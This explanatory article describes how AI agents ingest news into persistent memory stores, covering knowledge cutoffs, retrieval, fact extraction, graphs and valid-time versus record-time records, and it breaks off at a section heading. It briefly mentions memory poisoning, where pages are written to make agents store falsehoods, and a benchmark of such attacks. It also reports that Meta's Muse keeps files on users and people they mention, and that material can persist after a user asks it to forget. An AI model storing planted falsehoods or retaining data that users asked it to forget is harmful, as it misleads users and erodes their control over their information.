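# AI agents that read and remember the news, and the risks of constantly updated memory

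## Why a trained model falls behind the news, and what a memory adds

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that text well. When training ends, the weights stop changing. A model that finished training in spring may write fluently about elections, but its weights don't contain the result of an election held that autumn.

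An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions such as opening web pages, searching an inbox and saving files. An agent can read the news long after its model's training ended and save what it reads in a memory store, a collection of records outside the model's weights that it consults in later sessions. It can then answer questions about events too recent to be in the model's training data. But it also comes to depend on its records, which can go out of date or come from someone who wanted the agent to store a falsehood.

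In an invented example, a news agency reports on Monday that a ferry collision has killed 12 people. On Tuesday the toll is 19. On Wednesday the agency corrects it to 17 because it had counted two people twice, and investigators now blame an engine fire. On Thursday the transport minister resigns. An agent that read only Monday's report has the wrong toll and the wrong cause. An agent that read all four days' reports has a different problem, because its memory now holds three tolls and two causes for one accident. The changes also happened for different reasons. The change from 19 to 17 corrected a mistake, so 19 was never true, whereas the minister was in office until Thursday.

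### What the weights hold, and up to when

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, calls the information stored in a model's weights implicit memory. Each fact is stored as a pattern across many numbers, so a developer can't simply look up the entry for the minister of transport and change it. In experiments that the survey reviews, models memorised more facts when they were larger or made more passes over the training data, and they memorised frequent facts more reliably than rare ones.

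A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually announce one, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured it by testing models with questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and ended up with 1,713 questions, roughly seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question was who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on a particular morning. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the average grade dropped.

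For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the drop came in September 2023. OpenAI gives the cutoff as July 2024, while the model's own answer when asked is September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial drop in February 2023 and a near-total one in December 2024, just before its declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the two drops reflect several stages of training on different data. A model's knowledge of events often declines gradually, and it can thin out long before the cutoff its developer announces. Sonnet 4 was already some months behind the news when Anthropic released it in May 2025.

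The models also differed widely in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their last drop. Sonnet 4 declined 95% of these questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%. GPT-OSS-120B's average grade for that period was 0.19 out of 2, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

Outdated knowledge is harder to notice when a question doesn't seem to be about the news. The same researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether it would recommend intervention for factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model answered from older, laxer American thresholds without expressing doubt, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The researchers estimate that the model's knowledge ended in October 2023.

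These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have later cutoffs, but they also lag behind the news. Developers rarely make major updates to a finished model because retraining a large one is expensive and training on new material can damage its existing knowledge and skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Three ways to stay current

The simplest remedy is to search when a question comes in. The software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model the results along with the question, and the model answers from both. Choosing what text to give the model is called retrieval, and that text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Searching works well for the ferry, since a search on Friday finds Friday's articles. It works badly when nothing in the question prompts a search, as with the lead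 thresholds, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that the results may be incomplete even when the model does search.

A search also keeps no record of what it found. Suppose someone asks on Friday whether the official account of the accident has changed during the week. The newest articles describe an engine fire and may not mention that anyone first suspected a collision. An agent with a dated record of Monday's account can answer the question. It could even have pointed out the change on Wednesday, before anyone asked.

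Keeping such records is the second way to stay current. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one that carries information from one task into the next, whereas agents usually reset after each task. An always-on agent need not run around the clock; one that runs for a minute a day qualifies if what it stored yesterday can affect what it does today. The survey lists as an advantage that such an agent can adapt without any change to its weights. However, the designer can no longer reason about safety one task at a time, because the source of harm may already be in the agent's memory even when the prompt is harmless.

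The third way is to change the weights by training the model further on recent text. The model can then use the news in any answer without retrieving it, even when nobody would have thought to search for it. This training takes computing time and can make the model forget things it learned earlier, and a wrong death toll is much harder to remove from the weights than from a list of records.

Only a memory store and further training let knowledge accumulate between questions. A model given all the news in a very large context window would have to work through it again for every question. The news might also be too long to fit, since even the sample that Pęzik's team drew would come to some 40 million words at 500 words an item.

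### The update loop

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, write the working of a memory store as a short recursion. It carries over to news with little change. Let $M_t$ be the contents of the store after day $t$, and $D_t$ the new material of that day. The store starts empty, $M_0 = \emptyset$, and after each day's reading

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, D_t).$$

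The update $U$ stands for everything that happens between an article and a record: picking out claims, attaching dates, merging new records with old ones. Memory systems differ a great deal here. Among the five that Yang and colleagues tested, Mem0 keeps a collection of extracted facts, A-MEM keeps notes with links between them, and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations among them. When a question $q$ arrives, the software selects some records,

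$$c = r(M_t, q),$$

and the model answers from $q$ and $c$ together. Everything else in the store might as well not exist for that answer.

A common choice of $r$ uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Write $e(q)$ for the embedding of the question and $e(m)$ for that of a record $m$. A standard measure of their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them,

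$$\text{sim}(q,m) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m)\rVert},$$

and the software passes on the handful of records with the highest values.

In the set-up of Yang and colleagues, the agent retrieves from memory before each session and writes to it afterwards, so it always retrieves from memory as the previous session left it. If an agent on that schedule is asked for the toll on Wednesday morning, before it reads that day's news, it answers 19, a figure that is a day old through no error of the agent's own.

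Written out for three days, the recursion is

$$M_3 = U(U(U(\emptyset, D_1), D_2), D_3).$$

Monday's article enters only once, in the innermost bracket. Wednesday's update has only Wednesday's articles and what the first two updates stored. If Monday's update dropped the date of the accident, or stored the collision as an established fact when the article had called it a suspicion, no later step can recover the missing information from the store alone. To recover it, the system has to keep the original article or find it again.

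This loop can fail at four points, the first of which is when the agent writes to memory. It may skip an article, misread it, or store too little of it ("19 dead", without the name of the ship). Condensing old records also involves writing, and Ding and colleagues describe how it can delete the precise date or identifier that a later task needs while the summary still does well on general tests of recall.

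Records also need dates, because one that was accurate when written can mislead later. "The minister of transport is responsible for the inquiry" may have been true on Wednesday. If somebody else holds the office by Friday and nothing marks the record as expired, the agent can end up relying on it over a newer observation.

The search may also select an outdated death toll, because all three are about equally close in meaning to the question "How many people died on the ferry?" and the cosine formula has no term for time. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can even crowd out new evidence because it matches the question better.

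Once the records are in the context window, the model still has to determine how much to trust each one relative to the others and to what it learned in training. If the store did not keep the source, a record from a careful news agency looks much like one from an anonymous page. The anonymous page may also have been written to make agents store false or harmful records, which is known as memory poisoning.

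### From the Never-Ending Language Learner to agents with notes

The loop is older than today's language models. In January 2010 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read web pages day and night and extracted simple statements from them, such as that a name belongs to a city or that a company makes a certain product. The group gave it several hundred categories and relations, with a few examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that typically surrounded the examples, used those phrases to find new examples, and then used the new examples to find more phrases.

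Because that design uses $M_{t-1}$ to compute the update, mistakes in memory can lead to more mistakes. The New York Times reported the best-known case in 2010. NELL had correctly identified pies, breads and cakes as baked goods, but then it added "internet cookies" to the category. Since people write about deleting both internet cookies and files, NELL classified files as baked goods too, and further errors followed. NELL learned its categories jointly, so that membership in one could count against membership in another, and people occasionally corrected it, but neither safeguard prevented the cookie error.

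A present-day model would be unlikely to confuse the two kinds of cookie, but the feedback still occurs whenever an agent's old records influence what it writes next. Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark to interrupt one form of it. When a session ends, the material added to the store excludes the records retrieved at the start, so old memories are not copied in again as if they were new.

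Language-model agents with written memories date from 2023. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a model with a growing list of observations in plain English. Their software selected observations from the list by recency, importance and relevance. In the same year, Charles Packer and colleagues at Berkeley presented MemGPT, in which the model itself moves text between its context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between a computer's working memory and its disk. Packer's project is now called Letta and is another of the systems in the MemoryDojo tests.

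Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025 and found that output accelerated sharply in 2025. They sort the papers by whether the memory serves the user, with facts such as preferences and goals, or the agent, with its own experience and the skills distilled from it. News such as a ferry accident fits neither category well, and the products on sale have the same gap.

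### What the products of late 2026 store

OpenAI added a memory to its chatbot ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the notes tended to go out of date. A year later the company introduced a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes the memory from past conversations. The June 2026 version also updates what is already in memory, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that they went there in July 2026.

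OpenAI tested this with prompts whose correct answer depends on the passage of time. The success rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which leaves about one such prompt in four with a wrong answer. News is likely to be harder. An agent can tell from the date alone that a trip in July is over by August, but to learn that a reported death toll was wrong, it has to read another article and connect it with the right record.

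An agent can evidently follow the news every day without retaining any of it. ChatGPT's Pulse feature, for example, reads daily and prepares a personal briefing each morning. When it launched, VentureBeat reported that each briefing was available only for that day unless the user saved it as a chat.

The personal agents that appeared in the autumn of 2026 work for longer stretches without instructions. OpenAI presented its Dots on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works across the apps the user connects. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* adds that a dot carries context from one channel to another, so a project begun in ChatGPT can continue in the workplace chat program Slack. Between tasks, a dot does "proactive research". At least in the launch version, it does this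 by reading through connected apps and cannot control the browser by itself, so people overstate this ability when they sometimes describe it as browsing the web unprompted.

Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) noted that it was more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse will keep working after the user closes the app, return when something changes, and remember "what matters to a person". Its examples of memory are domestic, such as the dietary restrictions of friends coming to dinner. The announcement does not mention storing information about public events.

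TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour Muse updates files on the user and on people the user has mentioned, and every night it analyses the day's conversations. Meta did not dispute the findings and replied that users stay in control and can tell Muse to forget things. But TIME found that after a user asks Muse to forget something, the message from which Muse learned it may stay in the chat. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which relays an investigation by WIRED, mentions that Muse is to treat an invented detail on somebody's page as worse than a blank, a rule that would suit a news archive just as well.

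Frequent updating, background revision and retrieval are all in commercial use, and OpenAI and Meta mostly describe using them on information about the user's own life. News can still get in indirectly. Muse might keep a note of the accident because the user has a ticket for the ferry. ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and newsletters arrive by email. But a note saved because of a ticket or a newsletter may well still give Monday's toll when the correction comes out on Wednesday.

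## Turning a day's articles into stored records

An agent that follows the news in general has to handle thousands of articles a day. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents forecast events by replaying the news of early 2026 to them one day at a time. Its collection, drawn from 141 news sources with duplicates removed, held 7.12 million articles at the start and gained 244,000 more over 88 simulated days, or about 2,800 a day.

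Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and an English word takes slightly more than one on average. For *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected articles on six long-running news stories, with average lengths between 732 and 2,061 tokens depending on the story. At those lengths, a day's 2,800 articles come to between 2 and 6 million tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a context window of 1 million tokens and costs $10 per million tokens of input, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. One day of news would fill that window at least twice and cost between $20 and $60 to read once. A cheaper model would lower the cost, but the text still wouldn't fit in a window that size. All 88 days would come to between 180 and 500 million tokens.

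Ingestion is the series of steps that turns these articles into records. Few systems carry out every step described here, and many were built for conversations, but anyone building a news memory has to make all of the same decisions.

### From articles to claims

The system needs the date each article appeared. Publishers edit articles after publication, so a page fetched on Friday can show Wednesday's death toll under Monday's date. Goel and colleagues used Common Crawl News, an archive of dated copies that later edits don't affect. They decided against commercial search services after finding faults in those services' date filters.

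An article's date also helps a model interpret the text. *ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns news into dated facts. It gives the model the article's date so that it can work out what "a month ago" means. The system uses the publication date for an archive, and the time of collection is enough for a live feed. The event itself may have happened on a different date. An article of 23 January 2020 reported that a virus had spread to at least ten other countries, without saying when. The paper criticises the graph-building system Graphiti because it would record 23 January as the day the statement became true.

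News agencies sell the same text to many outlets, so Monday's report on the ferry may arrive dozens of times. Comparing the wording catches plain copies but misses rewritten versions, which become duplicate records if the software handles each article separately. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a pipeline that handled articles separately for a week and extracted 274 items from 89 of them. A reporter checked 20 of the items, and 4 were duplicates.

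To avoid this, the software can first group the articles that report the same event. Similar wording is a poor guide, because a report on a sports event in Paris resembles one on a sports event in Berlin, while two reports on the same election may share little text. Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time News Story Identification*, studied the problem with data from a media-monitoring company. Their hand-checked set of 6,400 Slovene articles contained 4,028 separate stories. The largest story had 134 articles, but half of the articles in the set (3,199) were the only ones on their story.

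Grouping gets much harder when articles arrive one at a time. Škvorc and colleagues measured agreement with the human grouping on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random grouping scores about 0. Their best method scored 0.84 when it had all the articles at once and single-article stories were left out. Two standard algorithms that place each article as it arrives scored 0.16 and 0.17. They raised the best one-at-a-time score to 0.57 by adding a model of topics and then merging groups with similar key terms. They also assumed that no story lasts longer than ten days, so an official report on the ferry published six months later would start a new story.

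A language model can make the final decision about which articles to group together. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a system for writing news timelines, finds summaries with similar embeddings and then uses a model to check, pair by pair, whether they describe the same event. The embedding search reduces the number of pairs to check, since comparing every pair among 2,800 articles would take almost 4 million checks. The system then gives each group the date that occurs most often in it.

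Next comes the extraction of claims, which Lairgi and colleagues do in two stages. A model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone. Another model call turns each statement into a fact with five parts,

$$(e_s,\; r,\; e_o,\; t_{\text{start}},\; t_{\text{end}}),$$

where $e_s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $e_o$ the object, and the two times mark when the fact began and stopped being true, if the text gives them. "The ferry accident killed 12 people on Monday" might become (ferry accident, death toll, 12, Monday, unknown).

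Lairgi and colleagues tested this on the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles about Covid-19, using a reference set of facts that human annotators had checked. GPT-4.1 found 41% of the facts when it worked directly from the paragraphs and 72% when it worked from the short statements. However, the share of its extracted facts that were missing from the reference set also rose, from 33% to 43%, because the splitting led the model to spell out things that the articles only implied. Dates were harder to extract, and even with the splitting, the model got both the content and the times right for only 35% of the reference facts.

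The results also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated the extraction on the same statements, two runs shared only about 54% of their combined facts, and only about 21% without the splitting. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a current model would probably do better on all these measures. Still, two copies of the same agent reading the same newspaper could end up with noticeably different memories.

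Some errors, such as invented sources, are easy to catch. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026), a memory system for conversations, has the model name the passage that supports each fact, and the software rejects the fact if that passage doesn't occur in the original text. This check doesn't catch cases where the model misreads a real passage.

Other errors come from storing a sentence without its surroundings. An agent that retrieves "He resigned yesterday" a week later can't tell who resigned or when. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces pronouns and relative dates when it writes the record, while the surrounding text is still available. It also saves money by calling the model once for a whole segment of conversation instead of after every exchange. It used 76% to 86% fewer tokens to build its memory than the note-based A-MEM. A news system could similarly make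 one call for each event instead of one for each article, although this would save nothing on the many stories with only one article.

### Linking, merging and dropping

A full name, a surname and "the minister" may all refer to one person, and a useful memory has to connect them. ATOM first looks for an exact match of name and type. If there is none, it compares embeddings that weight the name at 0.8 and the type at 0.2, and merges two entries if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. On the test articles, more than 99% of its merges were right, and it missed fewer than 1% of the merges it should have made.

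The method has trouble telling apart things with nearly the same name. Lairgi and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 and GPT-3.5, and two sister ships with numbered names would pose the same risk. Job titles are a separate problem. If the memory files everything under "minister of transport", after Thursday's resignation it will add the new minister's actions to the old minister's record.

The software then compares the new facts with those already in the store. ATOM merges two facts if subject, relation and object all match, and adds the new dates to the existing entry. That works well when a second newspaper confirms a toll of 12. If the newspaper instead reports 19, the objects differ, so ATOM stores the two tolls as unrelated facts. SodaMem checks only whether two facts have the same subject and relation. It would therefore detect that 12 and 19 conflict, and the software can then mark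 the older record as replaced. But the software has to identify which relations allow only one value. An accident has one death toll but can have many victims, and a second victim's name doesn't replace the first.

Merging can slow down as the store grows. Graphiti uses a language model to compare new names with all the earlier ones. ATOM uses only embeddings at this stage and merges many facts in parallel. In tests by Lairgi and colleagues, ATOM took 94% less time than Graphiti to build its graph.

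Finally, the system has to decide what to discard. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines simple rules with a model's single estimate of how useful an item will be. In its tests on conversations, the type of content was the most important factor. News value seems to be harder to judge. In the news-discovery pipeline, the model's and the reporter's scores were similar on average but matched exactly on only 27% of the items in the small sample. When the model scored an item lower than the reporter did, it tended to undervalue practical impact compared with technical novelty.

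A system can also delete records later. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, remove events that are older than a set limit or have few connections to other events. Both rules are risky for news. An age limit would eventually delete Monday's report of a collision, the only record of the first explanation. The connection rule would tend to delete stories that only one outlet covered, which were the large majority in the Slovene data.

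### The ferry story as records

Suppose 30 outlets carry the agency's report of a ferry accident on Monday. The system removes the copies and extracts two claims from the remaining article: that 12 people died and that a collision caused the accident. On Tuesday it has to match an article reporting 19 deaths to the same accident. The ship's name and the date of the accident help, especially if there was another ferry accident elsewhere that week.

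Wednesday's article gives a new death toll, the reason for the change and a new cause. A careless extraction would keep "17 dead" and drop the explanation that the agency had counted two people twice. The store would then show the toll falling from 19 to 17 with no explanation, and a later reader might conclude that two people had turned up alive.

Thursday's article is mainly about politics. Its text may resemble other reports on resignations more than it resembles the earlier reports on the ferry, so a system that groups by wording alone could file it separately. If everything goes well, the store contains these records:

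| Record | Subject | Relation | Value | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ferry accident | Death toll | 12 | Monday |
| 2 | Ferry accident | Cause | Collision | Monday |
| 3 | Ferry accident | Death toll | 19 | Tuesday |
| 4 | Ferry accident | Death toll | 17, after two people were counted twice | Wednesday |
| 5 | Ferry accident | Cause | Engine fire, according to investigators | Wednesday |
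| 6 | Transport minister | Status | Resigned | Thursday |

A complete record would also name the article it came from. In these six rows, the agent's only basis for choosing which toll to use is that one report is later than the others.

### Notes, passages and graphs

An agent can store the same information in several forms. The simplest is a text file that the agent rewrites as it learns more. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory for questions about building designs, one version of the agent goes through past sessions one at a time and decides after each whether to update a compact file. For the ferry, the file might contain a paragraph that gives the current toll and mentions the two earlier ones. People can easily read and correct such a file, and its prose can preserve the connection between events. But the file has to stay short enough for the context window, and the agent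 may lose details each time it rewrites it.

A second option is to split the articles into passages and store each one with an embedding. The agents in *FutureSim* searched a store of this kind, built from more than 7 million articles. Each search combined embeddings with keywords and returned five passages of 512 tokens, or about 2,600 tokens in total. This form keeps the original wording, including any doubts the journalist expressed, and skips the error-prone extraction of claims. It also scales to millions of entries. However, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), you can ask "what's most similar?" but not "what caused what?" The store also doesn't link a passage to a later one that corrects it.

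A graph of dated facts makes such connections explicit. Its nodes are people, places and events, and its links are relations such as "cause" or "holds the office of". Software can use it to find which ministers resigned within a week of a transport accident, even if no single article mentions the connection. The system loses anything the extraction misses unless it also keeps the article. It also loses doubt about a fact if the graph has no field for it. *AgentMemBench* (2026) warns that graph building is noisy because the software makes mistakes in recognising names and extracting relations.

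Whether a graph is worth building depends on the question. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a graph with other memories for an agent that writes software. On ordinary look-ups they tied. On tasks that required a complete set of related items, the graph scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a keyword search through the same content as plain text scored 0.25. On a public collection the figures were 0.90 and 0.34. The test also included a decision that the project had later reversed. The graph and Mem0, which stores extracted facts with embeddings, both gave the current decision every time. In the one case where the plain-text search ranked the outdated record above the current one, the agent used the current decision in only 1 of 13 trials.

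*Memanto* (2026) argues the opposite and presents a memory without a graph. It cites a test by Mem0's developers in which adding a graph improved results by only about 2%, and it adds that extracting facts makes each write take several seconds. The delay matters more in a conversation than in a system that reads the day's news overnight. The small gain is a stronger objection, but the questions in such tests mostly concern a user's past conversations, and an archive of news probably gets more questions about how people and events are connected.

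Many systems combine these forms, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes such hybrids as the norm in production. For news, a sensible combination is a graph for finding relevant facts, with each fact linked to its stored passage so the model can check the wording.

### What happens when stories mix

Lee and colleagues tested whether organising news by event helps a model. Their benchmark, StreamBench, contains 15,354 articles about 605 events from 2016 and from 2024–25. The events belong to six large stories, such as the California wildfires and two American presidential elections. The researchers divided each story into topics, such as a particular fire. The models read the articles in chronological order, in seven-day windows, with all the topics mixed together.

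This creates two kinds of confusion. Within a topic, old information can outnumber new information. For example, an early event in California's Dixie Fire had more articles than the latest one, so a model asked about injuries may pick up an outdated figure. Between topics, a model can attach a fact to the wrong event. It might include eight firefighters from the Bootleg Fire in an answer about the Dixie Fire. The ferry story has the first problem once more outlets have reported 19 deaths than 17, and would have the second if another ferry sank that week.

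The benchmark has three tasks: sorting the articles by topic, answering multiple-choice questions about what happened and what is currently true, and summarising the whole window. The researchers ran each task with the articles alone and then with an added set of facts arranged by event, covering people, places, results and details such as causes. They also varied the number of articles per event from one to ten.

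The tests covered seven models, all with openly available weights. The four small ones, with 1 to 4 billion weights, came from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. The three large ones were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. The organised facts raised the small models' scores by up to 4.37 points out of 100 in sorting and up to 9.63 in answering questions. The gain in sorting grew with the number of articles per event, from nothing with one article to the full 4.37 points with ten. Summaries barely improved on the main measure, which compares their wording with a reference text.

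Larger models needed the organised facts less, gaining only about one point in sorting. In answering questions they still gained 3 to 7.5 points and reached 94% to 97%, which leaves little room for improvement on this test. Three medium-sized models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, sorted articles worse with the organised facts in six of eight conditions. The benchmark doesn't cover any of the strongest models of 2026, but the trend suggests that they would gain less from organised facts on windows of this size. The trend doesn't necessarily apply to a store that covers years of news, because the model can't read all of it and depends on how the software organises it.

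The way Lee and colleagues built the test probably also makes the method look better than it is. They took the correct answers from the same organised facts that they later gave to the models. GPT-4o had extracted these facts, with human checking, after the events were complete, whereas a live system has to extract them as the news arrives.

Another comparison separates the effect of having the right facts from the effect of grouping them. Gemma 2 2B answered 80.3% of the questions correctly from the articles alone and 82.4% when a search selected the relevant articles. It reached 85.3% with the extracted facts as a plain list and 88.3% with the same facts grouped by event. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5 72B were 89.7%, 90.2%, 92.4% and 95.3%. Grouping added about 3 points for each model, out of a total gain of 8 points for the small model and 5.6 for the large one. These figures support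 a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that most of the improvement comes from organisation.

Organised facts helped most with counting things across several events, where accuracy rose by 11 points. They helped less with questions about who currently holds an office, which the models still answered wrongly 21% of the time. When asked for the current Israeli deputy defence minister, one model chose someone from an earlier event, even though its input included the right name. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on questions about the most recent update, perhaps because the model had more clearly presented candidates to choose from.

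### Fixed rules and learned policies

In most of the systems described so far, a developer decides in advance when the software writes to memory and how it handles a new fact. These rules are easy to inspect. If ATOM merges the entries for two ships, the developer can look up their similarity score and see that it was above 0.8. But the developer has to anticipate every case, and a threshold that works for the names of politicians may not work for the names of ships.

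The alternative is to let the model manage its own memory and train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned higher rewards. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Memory* with a system called AgeMem. The model decides when to add, update or delete records in its long-term store, and when to retrieve records into its context window, summarise text there or filter out what is irrelevant.

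Each training exercise has three stages. The model first reads some information and can save what seems useful. The software then clears the context window and gives the model unrelated messages as a distraction. Only then does the question arrive, and the model has to answer it with the help of what it saved. The model attempts each exercise several times. If attempt $k$ earns the reward $r_k$, and the rewards for that exercise have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

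$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Every step of the attempt receives the same advantage, including the decision to save a fact long before the question appeared. So a good answer encourages the saving that made it possible. It also encourages any pointless saving in the same attempt, which is one reason why the reward doesn't depend on the answer alone. It includes marks for the quality of the stored entries, for useful updates and deletions, and for economical use of the context window.

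Yu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, on questions from the HotpotQA collection. They tested both models on HotpotQA and on four sets of tasks in simulated environments, such as finding and moving objects in a household. The 7B model's average score was 28.1 without a memory, 33.4 with the memory operations but no training, and 42.0 after training. The 4B model scored 44.0, 45.6 and 54.3 in the same conditions, so it gained little from the operations until it was trained to use them. Both trained models also did better on average than the same models with Mem0 or A-MEM.

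Larger models may need less special training. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on the card game Slay the Spire and let it keep notes in a file. The notes improved its performance three times more than they improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a compromise between fixed rules and a trained model. It leaves the model and the store unchanged and adds a small controller that learns from successes and failures how to use the store.

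AgeMem's main weakness for news is that it was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions cover Wikipedia facts that don't change during an exercise. Training therefore gave the model little incentive to learn to handle corrections. Afterward, the 7B model added an average of 1.64 entries per question but made only 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions. A version for news would need exercises in which later articles contradict earlier ones, and a reward for keeping some outdated information. Otherwise, a model rewarded for deleting old entries might delete Monday's report of a collision as soon as it read about the engine fire.

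## Recording when a fact stopped being true

A store that holds three death tolls for one accident needs a way to mark two of them as out of date. Embedding similarity looks suited to this because the software already uses it to find duplicates. The software could compare each new record with the most similar old one and work out whether the new record repeats or contradicts it.

### Why similarity misses contradictions

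Suppose the store contains "The ferry accident killed 19 people". On Wednesday one outlet writes "The ferry accident killed 17 people", while another writes "Nineteen passengers and crew lost their lives at sea on Monday". The first sentence contradicts the record but differs from it by only one number. The second confirms the record in almost entirely different words, so its embedding may well be further from the record's.

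In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured this effect on 98 pairs of statements. In each pair, the new statement restated the original, contradicted it, added detail to it, or was about something else.

| New statement | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the original | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489 to 1.000 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534 to 1.000 |
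| Adds detail | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884 to 0.986 |
| Concerns something else | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408 to 0.615 |

On average, the contradictions were slightly closer to the original than the restatements were, because changing one value is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence.

Yadav also calculated how well similarity separates restatements from all the other pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen restatement has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen other pair. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.59, but that includes the unrelated pairs, which are easy to tell apart from restatements. Yadav's tables imply that the AUROC would fall below 0.5 without them.

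A strict threshold doesn't solve the problem. The best one in Yadav's tests treated a pair as a restatement if its similarity was at least 0.98, but 5 of the 15 pairs it accepted weren't restatements. That is 67% precision, and Yadav considers 95% the minimum for a safe automatic rule.

### Valid time and record time

Databases had to deal with changing facts long before language models. If a payroll office learns in March that an employee's salary rose in January, its database has to record both when the raise took effect and when the office learned of it. Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn published a taxonomy of time in databases in 1985, and SQL, the standard database query language, has supported tracking both dates since its 2011 version. According to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), most applications still make little use of this feature.

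Valid time is the period in which a fact holds in the world. Record time, which database researchers call transaction time, is the period in which the database contains the fact as its current version. The new salary has a valid time that starts in January and a record time that starts in March. A record with both looks like this:

$$(s,\; r,\; o,\; [v_1, v_2),\; [k_1, k_2)),$$

where $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the subject, relation and object, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the start and end of the valid time, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the start and end of the record time. A question now needs two dates as well. One is the day $v$ that it asks about, and the other is the day $k$ whose version of the store should answer it. The software selects the records for which $v_1 \le v < v_2$ and $k_1 \le k < k_2$.

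Suppose the agent already had a record of the transport minister's appointment before the ferry accident. By Thursday evening the store should contain these rows, among others:

| Claim | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| The minister is in office | From the appointment, no end | Until Thursday |
| The minister is in office | From the appointment to Thursday | From Thursday |
| The accident killed 19 people | From Monday, no end | Tuesday to Wednesday |
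| The accident killed 17 people | From Monday, no end | From Wednesday |

The resignation is a change in the world, so if someone asks on Friday who was minister on Tuesday, the store correctly names the old minister. The new toll corrects the earlier figure, so on Friday the store gives 17 for every day from Monday on, even though every newspaper had 19 on Tuesday. The store gives 19 only if someone asks what the agent had on record on Tuesday night. That can matter a great deal if the agent gave someone the figure that night and has to explain why.

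Monday's toll of 12 is a different case, because it was wrong as a count of the people the accident killed. But if the article said that rescuers had confirmed 12 deaths by Monday evening, that statement remains true. *How LLM Agents Reshape Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) makes the same distinctions for company data. A new document may give a figure for another date, show that a relationship has ended, or show that an existing record was wrong from the start. The paper's example of a correction is a company that amends a quarterly report to lower its operating profit from $200,000 to $150,000. The company never earned the higher figure, but an analyst who relied on it needs to be able to find it.

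### The supersession rule

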